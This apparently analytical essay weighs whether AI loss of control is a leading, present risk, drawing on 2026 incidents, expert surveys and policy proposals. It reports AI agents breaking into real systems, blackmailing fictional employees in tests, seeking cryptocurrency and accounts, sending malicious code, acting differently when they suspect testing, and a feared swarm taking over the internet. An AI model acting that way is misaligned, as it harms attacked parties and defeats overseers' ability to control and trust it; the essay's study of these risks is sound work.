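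Most of the rates still come from simulations, often with impossible tasks, and researchers still rely on what models write about themselves. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had decided that Claude's statements alone did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. Summerfield and colleagues had warned about a similar mistake a year earlier.

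Anthropic has also reported substantially less misbehaviour in its original blackmail tests, in which models had threatened fictional employees. Training can evidently reduce a behaviour in scenarios that developers know about, but the result is weaker evidence that it does so in scenarios they haven't thought of.

The incidents look more like recklessness than scheming. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide evidence. Mythos 5 did try to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. This largely fits Carlsmith's argument about power, since money and accounts were useful for a narrow goal, but the scale was very small and there was no sign of a longer plan.

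### What would show control falling behind

Testing the premise that control won't keep pace with capability requires measuring how fast each improves. One measure of control has improved quickly. The UK government reported that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable in some way. This measure also covers only protection against people who want to misuse a model, which is just part of keeping the model itself under control.

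Recent models misbehave less in tests, but people are becoming less able to confirm that they behave as well elsewhere. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had anticipated.

Ordinary use could provide better evidence if companies published the number of incidents along with the number of runs and the access each agent had. If the incident rate rose from one generation of models to the next, that would be strong evidence that control was not keeping up with capability, especially if companies had searched equally hard for incidents each time. A falling rate would be much more reassuring in ordinary use than in a simulation, because ordinary use gives models fewer cues that they are being tested.

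Which defences were working also matters. The July break-ins happened during hacking tests, with the usual safeguards switched off. A similar attack by a correctly isolated model with every safeguard running would be much more worrying, because the company could not prevent another by fixing a setting.

Another useful measure is how long it takes to notice a problem. Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, but Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow almost fourfold in that time. If problems keep taking that long to find, developers will learn about each model's failures only after releasing much more capable models.

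At least three of Anthropic's seven runs ended without anyone stepping in. One model used up its computing budget, another lost access to its target, and the third stopped by itself. These runs therefore provide no evidence about whether people could have stopped a model that kept going. A run that continued after its operators tried to shut it down would be the clearest sign that control was failing.

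## Whether loss of control is a leading risk, and a present one

Calling loss of control a present risk could mean that today's AI systems might cause a catastrophe. It could also mean that people need to act today, because later systems might be dangerous and protection takes time to build.

The claim about today's systems has little support. According to the Associated Press article by Veiga (2026), *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable loss of control. The report came out before the July break-ins. But even Mowshowitz (2026), who calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes there that safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems in practice.

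Less reassuringly, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. But a model could be unsafe to release because customers would misuse it, even if it could not escape human control.

### How far AI moves while a law is being written

The case for acting today depends on how long a response takes. Suppose a law takes 18 months to go from first draft to enforcement, and AI starts from the 40-hour time horizon METR reported in November.

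| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings in 18 months | 5 | 2.6 |
| Growth in task length | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| Horizon when the law takes effect | 1,280 hours (about 8 months of work) | 240 hours (6 weeks of work) |

Eighteen months is not a pessimistic assumption, because California was still working out how to implement its frontier AI law, SB 53, a year after passing it (Ziosi et al., 2026, *Trust but Verify*).

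The table shows urgency only if danger rises with task length. If danger rose in proportion, AI would be 32 times as dangerous by the time lawmakers' rules for today's AI took effect. But an AI that does what people want does not become 32 times as dangerous because it can work on a task for eight months instead of a week. Danger also depends on what the AI tends to do and what it has access to, and neither has a known doubling time.

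Danger might instead begin at some threshold, though nobody knows where it is. A law begun in November 2026 would take effect in May 2028. If AI becomes hard to control once it can do month-long tasks, the law would come too late, because AI would reach that point in July 2027 at the faster pace or February 2028 at the slower one. If the threshold is year-long tasks, the law would take effect two months before AI reaches it at the faster pace and 22 months before at the slower one. In this example, the threshold matters more than the growth rate.

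Governments can act much faster than this when they already have the legal power. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The speed that existing powers allow is a reason to create emergency powers early, even for people who doubt they will be needed, and it weakens the claim that governments must settle every rule now.

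### Probability, severity and neglect

A risk could be "leading" because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or because too few people are working on it. These standards can rank risks in opposite orders, as results from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel illustrate. The panel started with over 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them about AI disasters of different sizes.

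The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert gave a 1% chance that, by 2050, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of all people within a five-year period.

The smaller event is far more likely, but the larger one has a much higher expected death toll. A 62% chance of 50 deaths is 31 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of 800 million deaths is 8 million.

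This calculation is the main argument for putting extreme risks first. Its weakness is that it multiplies an enormous number by a probability that nobody can check. If the true probability were 0.01% instead of 1%, expected deaths would fall from eight million to 80,000, and we have no record of past catastrophes of this kind to help us judge which figure is right.

Neglect matters because extra effort usually does more good where few people are working. Cybercrime has police units, insurers and a whole security industry. Loss of control had much less attention until recently, but it is harder to call neglected after a year in which heads of the largest AI companies talked about it constantly. That attention has not yet led to much protection from Washington. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

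### What experts estimate

In 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some of the researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard later asked their audience nearly the same question. In an older study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters, some worried about AI and some sceptical, debated AI risk at length.

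| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same | None | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 10% |
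| Worried forecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical forecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |

None of these questions isolates loss of control, since all of them would count a catastrophe in which terrorists used AI to design a virus. The LEAP question, unlike the 2023 one, leaves out a future in which people lose all influence but stay alive. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, describes headlines that left out disempowerment and gave the 2023 result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

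The result depends heavily on who answers. People who choose to attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most, and the Harvard researchers name this as one likely reason for the gap, along with changes to the wording and two years of AI progress. Among the AI researchers, the median was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16%. Either figure could therefore be quoted as "what experts think".

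More discussion doesn't seem to settle the disagreement, since the worried and sceptical forecasters hardly moved towards each other. One of the best short-term tests they could think of would be expected to narrow their 20-point gap by only about one point.

LEAP's estimates bear most directly on whether growth in capability matters. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median estimate is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030 (1% against 0.08%). Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the estimates differ because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

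A rough comparison of LEAP's scenarios suggests that experts expect rapid AI progress to raise the total risk of catastrophe. In the rapid scenario, the median estimate for a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 is 15%. In the slow scenario, experts attribute about 30% of the total to AI, and if that share amounts to two percentage points, the total is about 7%. If experts were only attributing more disasters to AI because it was becoming part of everything, the total would be about the same in both scenarios.

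These forecasters may also have underestimated AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with AI in November 2026. The paper also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. An expert who was too cautious about mathematics isn't necessarily too cautious about catastrophe, but LEAP's rapid scenario deserves more weight than it did in 2025.

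### How loss of control compares with other AI risks

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Under business as usual, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, according to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary by one of the study's authors.

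"Catastrophe" here means over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina cost more than the financial threshold. Even so, the estimates look high. They would imply at least an 85% chance of one such catastrophe by about 2030 if the 18 risks were independent. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 of an event with the same financial threshold and a much lower threshold for deaths. Some of the difference may be because the risks overlap and LEAP didn't count intangible harm.

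The experts also named their top three concerns. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous AI capabilities, the closest of the top five to loss of control, tied for fourth with 21.6%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The leading risk had only about twice that support, and less than six points separated the top five.

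**Misuse.** People who rank misuse as the leading risk can point out that it doesn't require misaligned AI. Criminals and hostile states already have harmful aims and need only the means. Veiga reports that Anthropic blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that some attackers who ran into Claude's safeguards switched to open-source models, whose developers can't cut them off.

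Amodei puts cyberattacks first in order of arrival, with biological risks perhaps soon after and serious risks from autonomous AI possibly "not far behind". On that view, misuse is the leading risk today, though loss of control could overtake it. A biological attack could also be as severe as all but the worst loss-of-control scenarios, since an engineered disease would keep spreading after its makers were caught.

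One expert quoted in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* called **concentration of power** perhaps "the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. LEAP's experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. That is five times their estimate for a mass-death catastrophe by 2050 in the same scenario. People can recover from authoritarian rule, but it might last much longer if AI did the surveillance and policing.

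This risk also complicates the response to loss of control. A government that can halt any company's AI training has a powerful new tool, and so does a company that helps write the rules.

**Harms already happening.** Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. AI caused only part of those losses, but the median forecast among LEAP's experts is $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. Gebru and Bender, critics of the AI industry, have long argued that talk of a future apocalypse distracts from present harms such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media.

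The best reason to rank present harms first is that researchers can measure them, try a remedy and find out whether it worked. They can't do that with a catastrophe that must never happen even once. But a harm isn't the largest just because it is certain and measurable. Some policies can also address both kinds of risk. For example, a company that is liable for damage its agents do has a reason to prevent both fraud and break-ins.

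### The warnings of 2026

On 28 July, employees of several frontier AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number of signatures later reached 1,171. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

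They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but they did not request a slowdown itself. This is the most modest form of the argument about lead times, because it requires only a real chance that people will want to slow AI down before they have worked out how.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a group. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions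 of dollars.

Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman largely agreed within hours. Both companies promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

Security professionals were divided. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, because it consists of so many different networks and technologies.

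Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost of running an AI swarm. An ordinary botnet runs almost free on the devices it hijacks, but a swarm needs models and a lot of computing power. The provider of a commercial model can notice the swarm and cut it off, while an open model needs computers that somebody has to pay for. A swarm could steal some computing power from data centres, but hijacked routers and cameras can't run a frontier model.

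At the recent pace, task horizons grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in twelve, but the trend alone can't show whether that would be enough for a swarm to take over the internet. That depends on how well defenders do and on the bottlenecks Lee describes. Amodei gave few details of how the takeover would happen, which was one of the critics' main complaints. His forecast does have the merit of a deadline, since people will know by September 2027 whether any swarm has come close.

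PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the warnings met resistance in Washington. On 29 September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws based on five principles: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. VandeHei and Allen add that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government could block training or releases.

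A wait of 60 to 90 days is between half and four-fifths of the recent doubling time. It would give testers time to find problems, but it wouldn't give lawmakers the 18 months in the example above. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Whom the warnings serve

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb, but that don't suit the many small custom models businesses use.

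A $20 million compliance programme, for example, would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, and the EU's code of practice already applies to only a handful of companies. But small models that anyone can download and alter may pose their own risks, as VandeHei and Allen point out. An exemption wide enough to satisfy Sacks might leave those models without any rules.

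Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as self-interest. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws, and that complying with regulation should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to shut out competitors would have little reason to give up protection from stricter state laws or from lawsuits.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different criticism, that companies should not police themselves. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help preserve its lead. Karpf's criticism applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a danger as great as Amodei believes would be a reason for someone other than the companies to set the pace.

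We also can't judge the size of the risk from a company's motives. Warnings about AI can make the product sound powerful and attract investors, but reassurance also sells products. Some warnings come from people who gave something up to make them. Veiga reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, estimated a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's resignation is evidence of sincerity but not of accuracy, and the estimate is far above LEAP's.

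### How a low rating fits with an urgent warning

In November, the same month as Amodei's second essay, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security. The rating doesn't contradict Amodei's warning, because it covers one Anthropic model as it exists now. Amodei was writing about what a more capable swarm, which might come from any company, could do within a year.

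The two answers can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose five companies each have models with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a year. Most people would call that low for any one company. If the danger grew tenfold in a year, as task length does at the recent pace, each company's chance would be 1%, and the chance that at least one of the five had a disaster would be about 5%. This example assumes that danger grows in step with task length, which is unproven. The urgency of the 18-month law depends on the same link.

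Whether a probability counts as low also depends on how severe the possible harm is. Airlines would ground any aircraft with a one in 1,000 chance of crashing on each flight.

Amodei's September forecast assumed that future models would be about as misaligned as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In Anthropic's weakened-sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 misbehaved far less than Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. If that improvement is real and other companies match it, his assumption is wrong, and greater capability alone would not produce the swarm he fears. But Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested, which makes its good results weaker evidence, and OpenAI's models sent malicious code to outsiders more often as they became more capable. The low rating therefore gives reason to doubt that Mythos 5.2 will cause a catastrophe, but much less reason to stop preparing for its successors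 and competitors.
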